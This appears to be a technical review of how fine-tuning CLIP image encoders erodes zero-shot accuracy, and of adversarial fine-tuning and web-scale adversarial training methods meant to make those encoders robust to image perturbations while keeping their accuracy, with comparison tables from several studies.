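In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) measured the loss of accuracy directly as retention, the percentage of the pretrained model's zero-shot accuracy that remains after fine-tuning. He fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on small subsets of EuroSAT and OxfordPets, using four learning rates and three random seeds. After settling on the analysis, he added DTD (textures) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) to check the conclusions. He measured retention mainly on CIFAR-100, where the pretrained model scores 61.33 per cent.

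Xia compared full fine-tuning of the image encoder with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W=W_0+PQ.$$

If $W_0$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, the setting Xia used, $P$ has 8 columns and $Q$ has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 12,288 numbers. This limits the kinds of change that training can make. Xia chose the learning rate for each method by its accuracy on held-out images from the tuned dataset:

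| Tuned on | Method | Accuracy there (%) | CIFAR-100 retained (%) | Food-101 retained (%) | ImageNet renditions retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | full | 97.2 | 41.2 | 83.6 | 73.7 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 95.2 | 86.4 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| OxfordPets | full | 88.3 | 21.8 | 39.7 | 29.4 |
| OxfordPets | LoRA | 89.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| DTD | full | 71.8 | 21.4 | 33.8 | 38.4 |
| DTD | LoRA | 71.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 85.5 |
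| GTSRB | full | 94.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| GTSRB | LoRA | 80.8 | 67.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 |

After full fine-tuning on traffic signs (GTSRB), the model classified only about 4 per cent of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. LoRA preserved more accuracy, but this advantage is hard to judge because it also learned the traffic signs less well. On OxfordPets, however, LoRA was more accurate than full fine-tuning and still retained over four times as much of the model's earlier accuracy, so learning less can't be the only reason it preserves more.

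These losses are far larger than those Mukhoti and colleagues found with linear probes. Their model lost an average of 5.9 points on other datasets after standard fine-tuning on GTSRB, while Xia's lost 57 points of zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. The experiments differ in training data, learning rates and test sets, but much of the gap probably arose because Xia's image embeddings lost their alignment with the text embeddings. Xia trained a new linear classifier along with the image encoder and kept the text encoder frozen, so the training did nothing to preserve that alignment.

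The learning rate alone could determine how much accuracy a model kept on other datasets. For full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, CIFAR-100 retention fell from 55.0 per cent at the lowest rate to 3.7 at the highest. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) had found the same problem on ImageNet, where two learning rates that gave accuracies only 0.3 points apart could give accuracies as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift. Someone who chooses a learning rate by accuracy on the target dataset can therefore miss the loss elsewhere.

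Xia looked for a warning sign that needs no labelled test data. The best was centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar the original and fine-tuned models' features are on a few hundred unlabelled images. Across 48 runs, its rank correlation with retention was 0.96, and the correlation was just as high after the first of six training epochs.

The study covers only one family of CLIP models, short training runs and fewer than 2,000 training images per dataset, so its retention figures are poor predictors of retention after a long run on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Xing and colleagues' model kept 91 per cent of its average accuracy after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, which has more varied images.

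### Staying close to the original model

If forgetting comes from moving too far, a penalty on movement should reduce it. L2SP measures distance in the weights. With $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights of the image encoder, $\theta$ for the current ones and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, it minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2.$$

In the experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, L2SP forgot less than the other existing methods but was about a point less accurate on the tuned datasets. How far the weights move is a crude guide to how much the model's behaviour changes, because some weights can change a lot with little effect on the output. In one of Xia's comparisons, for example, training only the last block of the encoder at a high learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, yet it retained 83.8 per cent of CIFAR-100 accuracy,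 compared with 22.3 per cent for full fine-tuning.

Mukhoti and colleagues therefore proposed to penalise changes in the features. Their method, LDIFS, minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\Phi_{\theta}(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\Phi_\theta(x_i)$ joins together the features of training image $x_i$ from several layers of the encoder. Preserving the last layer alone didn't work well. When LDIFS started from a linear probe, average accuracy on the tuned datasets was 91.7 per cent, and linear-probe accuracy elsewhere rose by 0.9 points instead of falling.

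LDIFS applies its penalty only to the fine-tuning images, so it needs no images from the tasks it protects. In tests that fine-tuned on satellite images, the penalty also kept the features of CIFAR and traffic-sign images close to their original values.

Huang and colleagues argue that fixing every feature in place is stricter than necessary. Their method finds each image's nearest neighbours in the original feature space and trains the new model to keep them as neighbours, so a group of related images can move together. The full version also generates synthetic features to fill gaps in the data. Accuracy elsewhere rose by 1.5 points on the same ten datasets, at the cost of 17 per cent more training time. (Their figures for the older methods are identical to those of Mukhoti and colleagues, so they don't count as a replication.)

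Most of this evidence comes from linear probes, which don't test whether image features stay aligned with text embeddings. The neighbour penalty depends only on angles between image features, so the hypothetical rotation described earlier would not change it. LDIFS would penalise that rotation, which should make it the safer choice when text embeddings have to keep working as the classifier.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) trained CLIP on CIFAR-100 one group of classes at a time, then tested it on other datasets. Three methods improved on the original model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which resembles CIFAR-100 more than the other test datasets do, the best by 2.85 per cent. Methods that repeatedly trained on stored examples from earlier stages lost more zero-shot accuracy than methods that didn't.

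### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a remedy that leaves the training unchanged. They fine-tune CLIP as usual and then average each weight with its original value:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Here $\theta_1$ stands for the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha=0.5$ gives the halfway point, which the team recommends when nothing is known about the test data. The method, WiSE-FT, produces a single model that runs as fast as the original. For the largest CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, accuracy was as follows:

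| Weights | ImageNet (%) | Renditions (%) | Sketches (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Halfway | 86.8 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 76.9 |

The model halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights outperforms both of those models in every column. This is surprising because a neural network's output is not linear in its weights, and averaging two networks trained from separate random starts gives a useless one. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and here it seems to stay in a region where every model on the straight line between the old and new weights performs well, though nobody has fully explained why.

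The fine-tuned and original models also make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues examined the simpler case in which only the final classifier changes, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the original was more confident on most of the shifted datasets, so the averaged output tended to follow whichever model was more reliable on that data.

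Those tests kept ImageNet's categories and changed the style of the images. Ilharco and colleagues tested whether averaging also preserves accuracy on unrelated tasks. On nine tasks that CLIP did badly, including traffic signs and house numbers, averaging raised the accuracy of a ViT-L/14 model by 15 to 60 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. They chose $\alpha$ using validation images from both the new task and a task they wanted to protect, but the best value hardly depended on which protected task they used. Plain fine-tuning on the nine tasks in sequence had lowered the small model's accuracy by 4.6 points, but averaging after each task raised it by 11.

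Averaging also works on Xia's narrow datasets. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, moving the weights halfway back to their original values raised CIFAR-100 retention from 43.9 to 90.8 per cent, with 94.5 per cent accuracy on EuroSAT. That is close to what LoRA achieved. The recovery suggests that the loss of alignment from fine-tuning is largely reversible if someone has kept the original weights.

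WiSE-FT gave less favourable results in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which applied it to the smaller ViT-B/16 model. Accuracy rose from 68.35 to 82.50 per cent on ImageNet and from 48.30 to 51.60 on sketches, but fell from 77.60 to 75.10 on renditions and from 50.10 to 47.60 on a set of unusually difficult photographs. The model's size may be part of the reason, since Ilharco and colleagues found that averaging works better on larger models. *MERGETUNE* (2026) also describes simple averaging as unstable, and replaces the fixed formula with further training that looks for weights connected to both the original and fine-tuned models by low-error paths. It compared lighter methods, which train only a small part of the model or its prompts, and found none that consistently beat the original CLIP on all 11 test datasets.

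Neither fine-tuning nor averaging makes CLIP harder to attack. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, the original, fine-tuned and averaged models all classified at most 0.01 per cent of attacked images correctly, on ImageNet and on every shifted version of it.

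## The case for adversarial fine-tuning anchored to the original model

Adversarial fine-tuning puts the defence into the weights of CLIP's image encoder. Its supporters accept that fine-tuning can lower accuracy on other datasets, but think a training objective tied to the original model can keep the drop small. The fine-tuned encoder has the same structure as the original, so it classifies images just as quickly. It also resists attacks on datasets it was not trained on.

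An adversarially fine-tuned encoder can protect every system that uses it. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, call CLIP a "single point of failure" because attacks that break it also fool the language models built on its image features. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this defence by replacing only LLaVA's encoder. Their targeted attack at 2/255, which had always succeeded with the original encoder, failed in all 150 cases with each of four such encoders.

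This kind of defence is also easier to test fairly than one that adds extra steps. It consists only of weights, so an attacker who computes gradients through the fine-tuned encoder is attacking the whole defence.

### Training on attacked images

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) is the method that Mao and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It teaches the image encoder to match attacked images with the text for their correct class. The text encoder stays frozen, and training repeats these steps:

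1. Take a batch of labelled images, with one prompt for each class in the dataset.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation of each image that raises the cross-entropy loss.
3. Adjust the image encoder's weights to lower the same loss on the attacked images.
4. Compute new attacks for the next batch, because the old ones may not work on the updated encoder.

With $\theta$ for the image encoder's weights and $p_y$ for the softmax probability of the correct class, the objective is

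$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta_i;\theta).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

Mao and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 model on ImageNet for ten epochs, with two PGD steps per attack and a budget of 1/255. Robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns extra input values and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning worked better when the loss used class texts, and prompt tuning worked better when it didn't. Wang and colleagues later found that visual prompts also lowered clean accuracy more than fine-tuning did. With TeCoA's loss, clean accuracy averaged 28.50 per cent with prompts and 46.99 with fine-tuning, compared with 59.98 for the original model.

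Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. One is that it depends only on the texts of the training classes, so it does nothing to keep image embeddings aligned with other texts. For example, ViT-B/32's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and TinyImageNet's 200 class texts can span at most 200 of them. If the part of an image embedding outside this span rotates within the remaining dimensions, the loss doesn't change. But the image's similarity to a prompt for a dish or an aircraft usually does, because such prompts usually lie partly outside the span. ImageNet has enough classes to span the whole space, but the loss still only rewards an image embedding for being more similar to the correct class's text than to the other 999.

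The other weakness is that cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change that length freely. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA and similar systems use the embeddings without normalising them.

### Following the original model's predictions

PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), by Wang and colleagues, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms. It generates attacks in the same way, but then passes each attacked image through a frozen copy of the original encoder as well as the one in training. Let $P_\theta(x)$ be the list of class probabilities from the encoder in training, $P_{\theta_0}(x)$ the list from the original, and $x'$ the attacked image. The loss for one image is

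$$-\log p_y(x';\theta)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x')\,\|\,P_{\theta_0}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x')\,\|\,P_\theta(x)\big).$$

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are equal. The $\alpha$ term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's. The $\beta$ term encourages the new model to give the same answer whether or not someone has attacked the image.

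Wang and colleagues trained PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet with $\alpha=\beta=1$. Across 16 datasets, it averaged 31.95 per cent robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 and 55.71 per cent clean accuracy, which are 4.99 and 8.72 points higher than TeCoA. The PGD attack was weak, since undefended CLIP still scored 17.38 per cent under it, but PMG-AFT's lead was larger under AutoAttack, where it scored 17.91 per cent and TeCoA scored 10.33.

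Of the two added terms, $\alpha$ accounts for the gain in clean accuracy and $\beta$ for most of the gain in robust accuracy. With the $\alpha$ term alone, clean accuracy rose from TeCoA's 46.99 per cent to 58.28, close to the original model's, while robust accuracy rose only 1.48 points. Adding the $\beta$ term raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6.

PMG-AFT shares TeCoA's weakness of comparing probabilities only over the training classes. The original model it follows is also unreliable on attacked images. When training begins, the two encoders are identical, so an attack that fools the new model also fools the original, and the $\alpha$ term pulls the new model towards a wrong answer. This problem should ease as the encoders diverge. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) avoids it in its main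 term by using the frozen model's predictions on the clean image as the target. It also penalises the distance between the two encoders' embeddings of the attacked image, so it doesn't rely on class probabilities alone.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection to matching predictions. Lu, Tao and colleagues found that attacks often make CLIP more confident as well as wrong, so their training objective covers the model's uncertainty as well as its accuracy. They report that their method preserves clean accuracy and is about as robust as earlier methods.

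### Restoring the original embedding

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), by Schlarmann and colleagues, does without labels, class texts and the text encoder. It stores the original encoder's embedding of each clean image, searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output furthest from it, and trains the new encoder to move the output back. With $\phi_\theta(x)$ for the image embedding before any scaling, the objective is

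$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\phi_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-\phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

This target suits preservation better than those of TeCoA and PMG-AFT because it specifies the whole embedding, including its length and the directions that no training class uses. The attack budget includes a perturbation of zero, so if the loss is small, the new encoder must give nearly the original embedding for the clean image as well as for every attacked version. A single loss term therefore trains the encoder for both robustness and preservation, which conflict only if the encoder can't satisfy both.

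Schlarmann and colleagues prove that staying close to the original embedding also preserves its similarity to any text. If $\psi(t)$ is the embedding of a text $t$, then

$$\big|\cos(\phi_\theta(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\theta_0}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2.$$

For example, if an embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.05, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.01. A lead of 0.03 for the correct class can then shrink by no more than 0.02, so the prediction stays the same.

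In practice, fine-tuning moves the embeddings too far for the theorem to guarantee this. On clean ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 32.7 for a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, or a distance of about 5.7. For the theorem to limit the change in similarity to 0.01, the embeddings would have to be more than 1,100 units long. They are probably far shorter, since even an attack on the original CLIP moves them by only about 30. Still, FARE kept its embeddings much closer to the original than TeCoA, which had an average squared distance of 236.9.

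The team trained ViT-L/14 encoders for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per attack. This took about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP. They then tested the encoders on 13 other datasets, using two attacks from AutoAttack:

| Encoder | Clean (%) | Attacked at 2/255 (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
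| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE trained at 4/255 was better than TeCoA trained at 2/255 in all three columns. When both were trained with the same perturbation budget, FARE's clean accuracy was about seven points higher. The advantage is clearest on narrow categories such as car models, where the original model scored 77.9 per cent, compared with 70.5 for FARE and 50.1 for TeCoA, both trained at 2/255.

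FARE's target did not help on EuroSAT's satellite images. The original model scored 62.6 per cent, while FARE trained at 2/255 scored 25.4 and TeCoA 26.1. FARE only restores the embeddings of its training images, which come from ImageNet, and few ImageNet images look like satellite images.

Preserving the embedding's length seems to help LLaVA. Across four captioning and question-answering datasets, LLaVA's average score on clean images was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE trained at 2/255 and 61.6 with the corresponding TeCoA encoder. LLaVA was also wrong about whether an object was present less often with FARE than with TeCoA, though more often than with the original.

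### The loss after training on TinyImageNet

The main criticism is that clean accuracy falls too far on datasets outside the training set. Xing and colleagues trained all three methods on TinyImageNet at 1/255, using two PGD steps per attack, and tested the ViT-B/32 encoders on the usual 16 datasets:

| Encoder | TinyImageNet, clean (%) | Average clean (%) | Average under PGD-10 (%) | STL10, clean (%) | Food101, clean (%) | FGVCAircraft, clean (%) |
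|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.64 | 61.51 | 2.70 | 96.40 | 83.88 | 20.10 |
| TeCoA | 70.86 | 40.25 | 26.54 | 87.40 | 29.98 | 5.31 |
| PMG-AFT | 66.85 | 42.30 | 28.76 | 88.56 | 36.61 | 5.55 |
| FARE | 73.63 | 51.02 | 20.00 | 91.72 | 55.31 | 10.86 |

TeCoA retained 65 per cent of the original model's average clean accuracy, PMG-AFT 69 per cent and FARE 83 per cent. Accuracy fell least on objects in broad categories and most on dishes and aircraft. TeCoA misclassified more than two thirds of the dishes in Food101. Xing and colleagues conclude that people should use adversarial fine-tuning sparingly on large pretrained models.

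Training against stronger attacks reduced clean accuracy further. With a training perturbation budget of 4/255, average clean accuracy fell to 35.57 per cent for TeCoA, 37.58 for PMG-AFT and 46.17 for FARE. Robust accuracy at the same budget was only 10.03, 10.70 and 3.67 per cent, respectively.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the original papers. Wang and colleagues also trained PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet, and their model lost only 4.3 points of clean accuracy, whereas the one Xing and colleagues trained lost 19.2. Xing and colleagues found that image preprocessing strongly affected results on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10, so they used CLIP's recommended procedure throughout. They also used no images from the test datasets to monitor training. These precautions make their figures more trustworthy for PMG-AFT trained on TinyImageNet.

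FARE uses no labels and aims to reproduce the original embeddings, so it should leave accuracy on its training dataset roughly unchanged. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested a ViT-B/32 encoder trained at 1/255, its ImageNet accuracy only fell from 62.2 to 62.1 per cent. The rerun's 16-point rise on TinyImageNet is difficult to explain from FARE's loss, and suggests that something in the rerun differed from the published method.

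### Less responsive encoders

Xing and colleagues also found that adversarially fine-tuned encoders respond much less to small changes in an image. They added random noise $n$ to clean images sampled from the 16 datasets and measured how far the embedding moved, relative to its length:

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\|\phi_\theta(x+n)-\phi_\theta(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_\theta(x)\|_2}.$$

Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced this ratio. The team interprets this as damage to the encoder's expressive power, meaning its ability to register fine visual differences. As support, they cite a test-time defence that relies on this ability and helped fine-tuned encoders less than it helped the original.

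Adversarial fine-tuning is partly meant to reduce the encoder's sensitivity. If shifting each pixel by one brightness step can no longer change the prediction, the encoder must respond less to at least some small changes. Ignoring random noise is harmless because the noise contains no information about what is in the picture, but ignoring small details that distinguish one dish or aircraft from another is harmful.

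The pattern of losses is consistent with that kind of damage. TeCoA lost about three quarters of the original accuracy on aircraft models and less than a tenth on STL10's ten broad classes. But fine-tuning on clean TinyImageNet images also lowered accuracy on Food101 by 19 points, so reduced sensitivity can't be the whole cause. TinyImageNet's images are only 64 by 64 pixels, and training on them may itself make an encoder less responsive to fine detail. Measuring responses to meaningful details, such as the shape of a wing, would distinguish these explanations better than measuring responses to noise.

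### Broader data and larger encoders

Supporters can reply that TinyImageNet is a poor choice of training set. Xing's later work with another team supports them. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, trained the same three methods on ImageNet, which has five times as many classes. The encoder, training budget and number of PGD steps matched those of the earlier study, though the learning rate was higher. The table compares the results on the 14 datasets that the two studies share:

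| Method | Clean after TinyImageNet (%) | Clean after ImageNet (%) | PGD-10 after TinyImageNet (%) | PGD-10 after ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 39.9 | 51.4 | 25.5 | 33.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.2 | 54.3 | 28.0 | 35.9 |
| FARE | 51.1 | 59.5 | 20.7 | 21.9 |

The original model scored about 62 per cent on clean images in both studies, so the losses can be compared. Training on ImageNet cut the loss of clean accuracy by more than half for all three methods and raised robust accuracy. FARE retained 96 per cent of the original's clean accuracy, PMG-AFT 87 per cent and TeCoA 83 per cent. TeCoA's accuracy on Food101 rose from 29.98 to 55.79 per cent. Most of the damage in the 2025 comparison therefore came from the choice of training set and settings rather than from adversarial fine-tuning itself. But PMG-AFT's clean accuracy was only 2.9 points above TeCoA's, compared with 8.72 points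 in its own paper.

Results differ on whether FARE gives up robustness in exchange for clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 encoders at 1/255 and found almost equal robust accuracy at that budget, 38.0 per cent for FARE and 38.2 for TeCoA. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, FARE's robust accuracy was 12 points below TeCoA's. The number of attack steps during training may explain the difference, since Schlarmann and colleagues used ten and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* used two. When FARE's training begins, the new encoder is identical to the original, so the loss on the clean image is zero and so is its gradient. PGD must therefore start from a random point to get a useful direction, and two steps leave little time to find a strong attack.

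Encoder size also matters. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at 4/255 on both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, with the same learning rate. Average clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets fell from 64.1 to 48.6 per cent for the smaller encoder and from 73.1 to 61.1 for the larger, so the smaller kept 76 per cent of its original accuracy and the larger kept 84. The larger encoder was also more robust, with 32.4 per cent accuracy under attack at 4/255, compared with 21.9 for the smaller. Raising the smaller encoder's learning rate tenfold lowered its clean accuracy by another 4.2 points.

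### Newer training data and objectives

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* also introduces AdvFLYP, which in effect continues CLIP's original training with attacked images. It replaces the labelled dataset with a million image-text pairs sampled from LAION-400M. Each attack perturbs a whole batch of images together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss. The image encoder then learns to match the attacked images with their own captions, while the text encoder stays frozen.

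A full version adds two penalties. One works on predictions, much as in PMG-AFT. The other works on embeddings, and keeps the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image close to both its own embedding of the clean image and the original encoder's embedding of the attacked image. The results on 14 datasets were:

| Method | Trained on | Clean (%) | AutoAttack at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 62.03 | 0.05 |
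| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| FARE | ImageNet | 59.45 | 20.97 |
| TGA-ZSR | ImageNet | 53.28 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | web pairs | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP, embedding penalty | web pairs | 57.50 | 35.01 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | web pairs | 55.84 | 37.74 |

AdvFLYP with only the embedding penalty best supports the claim that training can limit the loss of clean accuracy. It was more robust than TeCoA and lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy, while TeCoA lost 10.7. The prediction penalty increased robustness further but reduced clean accuracy.

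Both the captions and the variety of the web images seem to contribute. When the team wrote captions for ImageNet with a language model and trained on those, robustness improved over the earlier methods, but by less than with web pairs. More web pairs gave steadily better results. (Wang and colleagues had found that an embedding penalty made PMG-AFT worse. The AdvFLYP team thinks it helps in their case because attacks on noisy web pairs distort the embeddings more.)

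TGA-ZSR shows that newer methods can look robust under PGD but fail under a stronger attack. It trains the encoder to keep its attention on the parts of an image that match the class text. When the team reran the released code, TGA-ZSR scored 37.93 per cent under PGD-10, higher than TeCoA, PMG-AFT or FARE, but only 0.07 per cent under AutoAttack. The other three each lost less than two points when the attack changed from PGD-10 to AutoAttack, so their robustness at 1/255 holds under the stronger attack. But robustness falls quickly at larger budgets. At 4/255, TeCoA scored 2.49 per cent under AutoAttack and the full version of AdvFLYP scored 3.98.

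*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the attacks used in training instead of the images. An attack aimed at "a photo of a" plus the class name may not transfer to richer descriptions of the same class. In the paper's test on six kinds of animal, every attack lowered the image's similarity to the standard prompt, but only 64.8 per cent lowered its similarity to descriptions written by a language model. The proposed method, SAFT, uses a language model to write several descriptions of each class, discards those that stray from the class's meaning, and computes attacks against all the remaining descriptions together. Over 15 zero-shot datasets, it improved average robust accuracy by at least 3.85 per cent over earlier methods and had the second-highest clean accuracy.

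None of these changes preserves accuracy on every kind of image. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the original CLIP scored 29.71 per cent. PMG-AFT scored 12.32 and the full version of AdvFLYP 13.32, so the web data barely helped. Accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 38.32 per cent to 28.74 with FARE and to 24.43 with the full version of AdvFLYP, even though FARE lost less than three points on average.

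## The case for adversarial training on web-scale data

Defences that fine-tune CLIP usually do so on ImageNet or TinyImageNet, which are far less varied than its original training data. Supporters of web-scale training blame this narrow data for the accuracy that fine-tuned models lose on other datasets. They favour adversarial pre-training, which includes attacks in the original training and uses data as varied as CLIP's own, so that an encoder learns to recognise cars, dishes and sketches while learning to resist attacks on those images.

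The leading example of adversarial training on web-scale data is ΔCLIP ("delta CLIP"), which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Double Visual Defense*. They hypothesise that fine-tuned models overfit severely to ImageNet because its images lack diversity.

### How ΔCLIP learns

ΔCLIP trains on DataComp-1B, a public collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs filtered from 12.8 billion found on the web. The team mixed the web captions in equal parts with more detailed captions written by an AI model. Training works as follows:

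1. Train a text encoder on unaltered images and their captions, then freeze it.
2. Take a batch of image-caption pairs and use PGD to perturb the images so that they fit the wrong captions better, which raises CLIP's contrastive loss.
3. Adjust the image encoder, which starts from scratch, to match the attacked images with their own captions. An extra loss term also trains the model to generate the captions.
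4. Repeat with new batches, moving to larger images and stronger attacks in two later stages.

The schedule keeps the cost manageable. ΔCLIP's encoder cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so larger images take more work. Each PGD step needs one pass forward and back through the network, and the weight update needs another. For $n$ images of $m$ patches with $k$ attack steps, the computation is therefore roughly proportional to

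$$n\,m\,(k+1).$$

The last column below applies this formula to the published schedule:

| Stage | Image width (pixels) | Patches | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed | Share of computation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52 |
| 2 | 224 | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28 |
| 3 | 336 | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20 |

Using the third stage's settings throughout would have cost about nine times as much.

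The idea comes from AdvXL, an earlier project by some of the same researchers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested such schedules on ImageNet. Starting with small images lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points, from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent, and one attack step in the long first stage worked as well as three. Without the short final stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3 per cent.

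ΔCLIP uses a ViT-H/14 image encoder, which has about twice as many parameters as ViT-L/14. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

### Results against the fine-tuned models

Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with four ViT-L/14 models. Two have no defence: OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation trained on LAION-400M. The other two are OpenAI's model after TeCoA or FARE fine-tuning on ImageNet at 4/255. The attacks were two from AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255. The averages cover the 14 datasets other than ImageNet:

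| Model | ImageNet, clean (%) | Average, clean (%) | Average, attacked (%) | ImageNet-A, clean (%) | StanfordCars, clean (%) | StanfordCars, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.5 | 72.2 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8 | 69.8 | not tested | 46.5 | 89.6 | not tested |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 48.7 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 55.4 | 22.9 | 23.7 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
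| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.1 | 91.7 | 88.0 |

(The zeros for OpenAI's model come from a version that takes 336-pixel images.)

TeCoA lost less than one point of accuracy on ImageNet but 51 points on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, where FARE lost 47. Both lost at least 25 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions. ΔCLIP's average clean accuracy is close to that of the undefended models, and its average accuracy under attack is more than twice that of either fine-tuned model. The largest gap is on StanfordCars, where ΔCLIP classified 88.0 per cent of attacked images correctly and FARE classified 12.7 per cent.

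ΔCLIP did badly on EuroSAT's satellite images. It scored 37.8 per cent on clean images, compared with more than 62 per cent for both undefended models. Under attack it scored 5.0 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for FARE. So training on varied web data doesn't guarantee broad robustness.

ΔCLIP scored 25 points below OpenAI's model on ImageNet-A, but OpenCLIP, which had no adversarial training, scored no higher. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute OpenAI's lead there to its private training data. Likewise, some of ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on cars probably comes from the public web data, because OpenCLIP also beats OpenAI's model on StanfordCars by almost 12 points.

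### Separating the data from everything else

These results can't show that data made the difference, because ΔCLIP's encoder is also larger than FARE's, takes larger images and was trained on more than 2,000 times as many attacked images, counting repeats. There is no ViT-H/14 trained on the same data without attacks, so the clean accuracy that ΔCLIP lost is unknown. Such a model would probably beat OpenAI's smaller one, in which case the true loss is larger than it appears in the table.

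Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, provide a comparison at equal size. They built versions of LLaVA around several robust encoders. AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H learned from attacked web images and captions. AdvXL-H had similar web training, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The captioning scores are averages over two datasets, and TextVQA asks questions about text in images:

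| Encoder | Size | Trained on attacked images from | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked at 8/255 | TextVQA, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | ViT-L/14 | none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 42.9 |
| FARE | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 31.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | ViT-L/14 | the web | 96.1 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | ViT-H/14 | the web | 100.0 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
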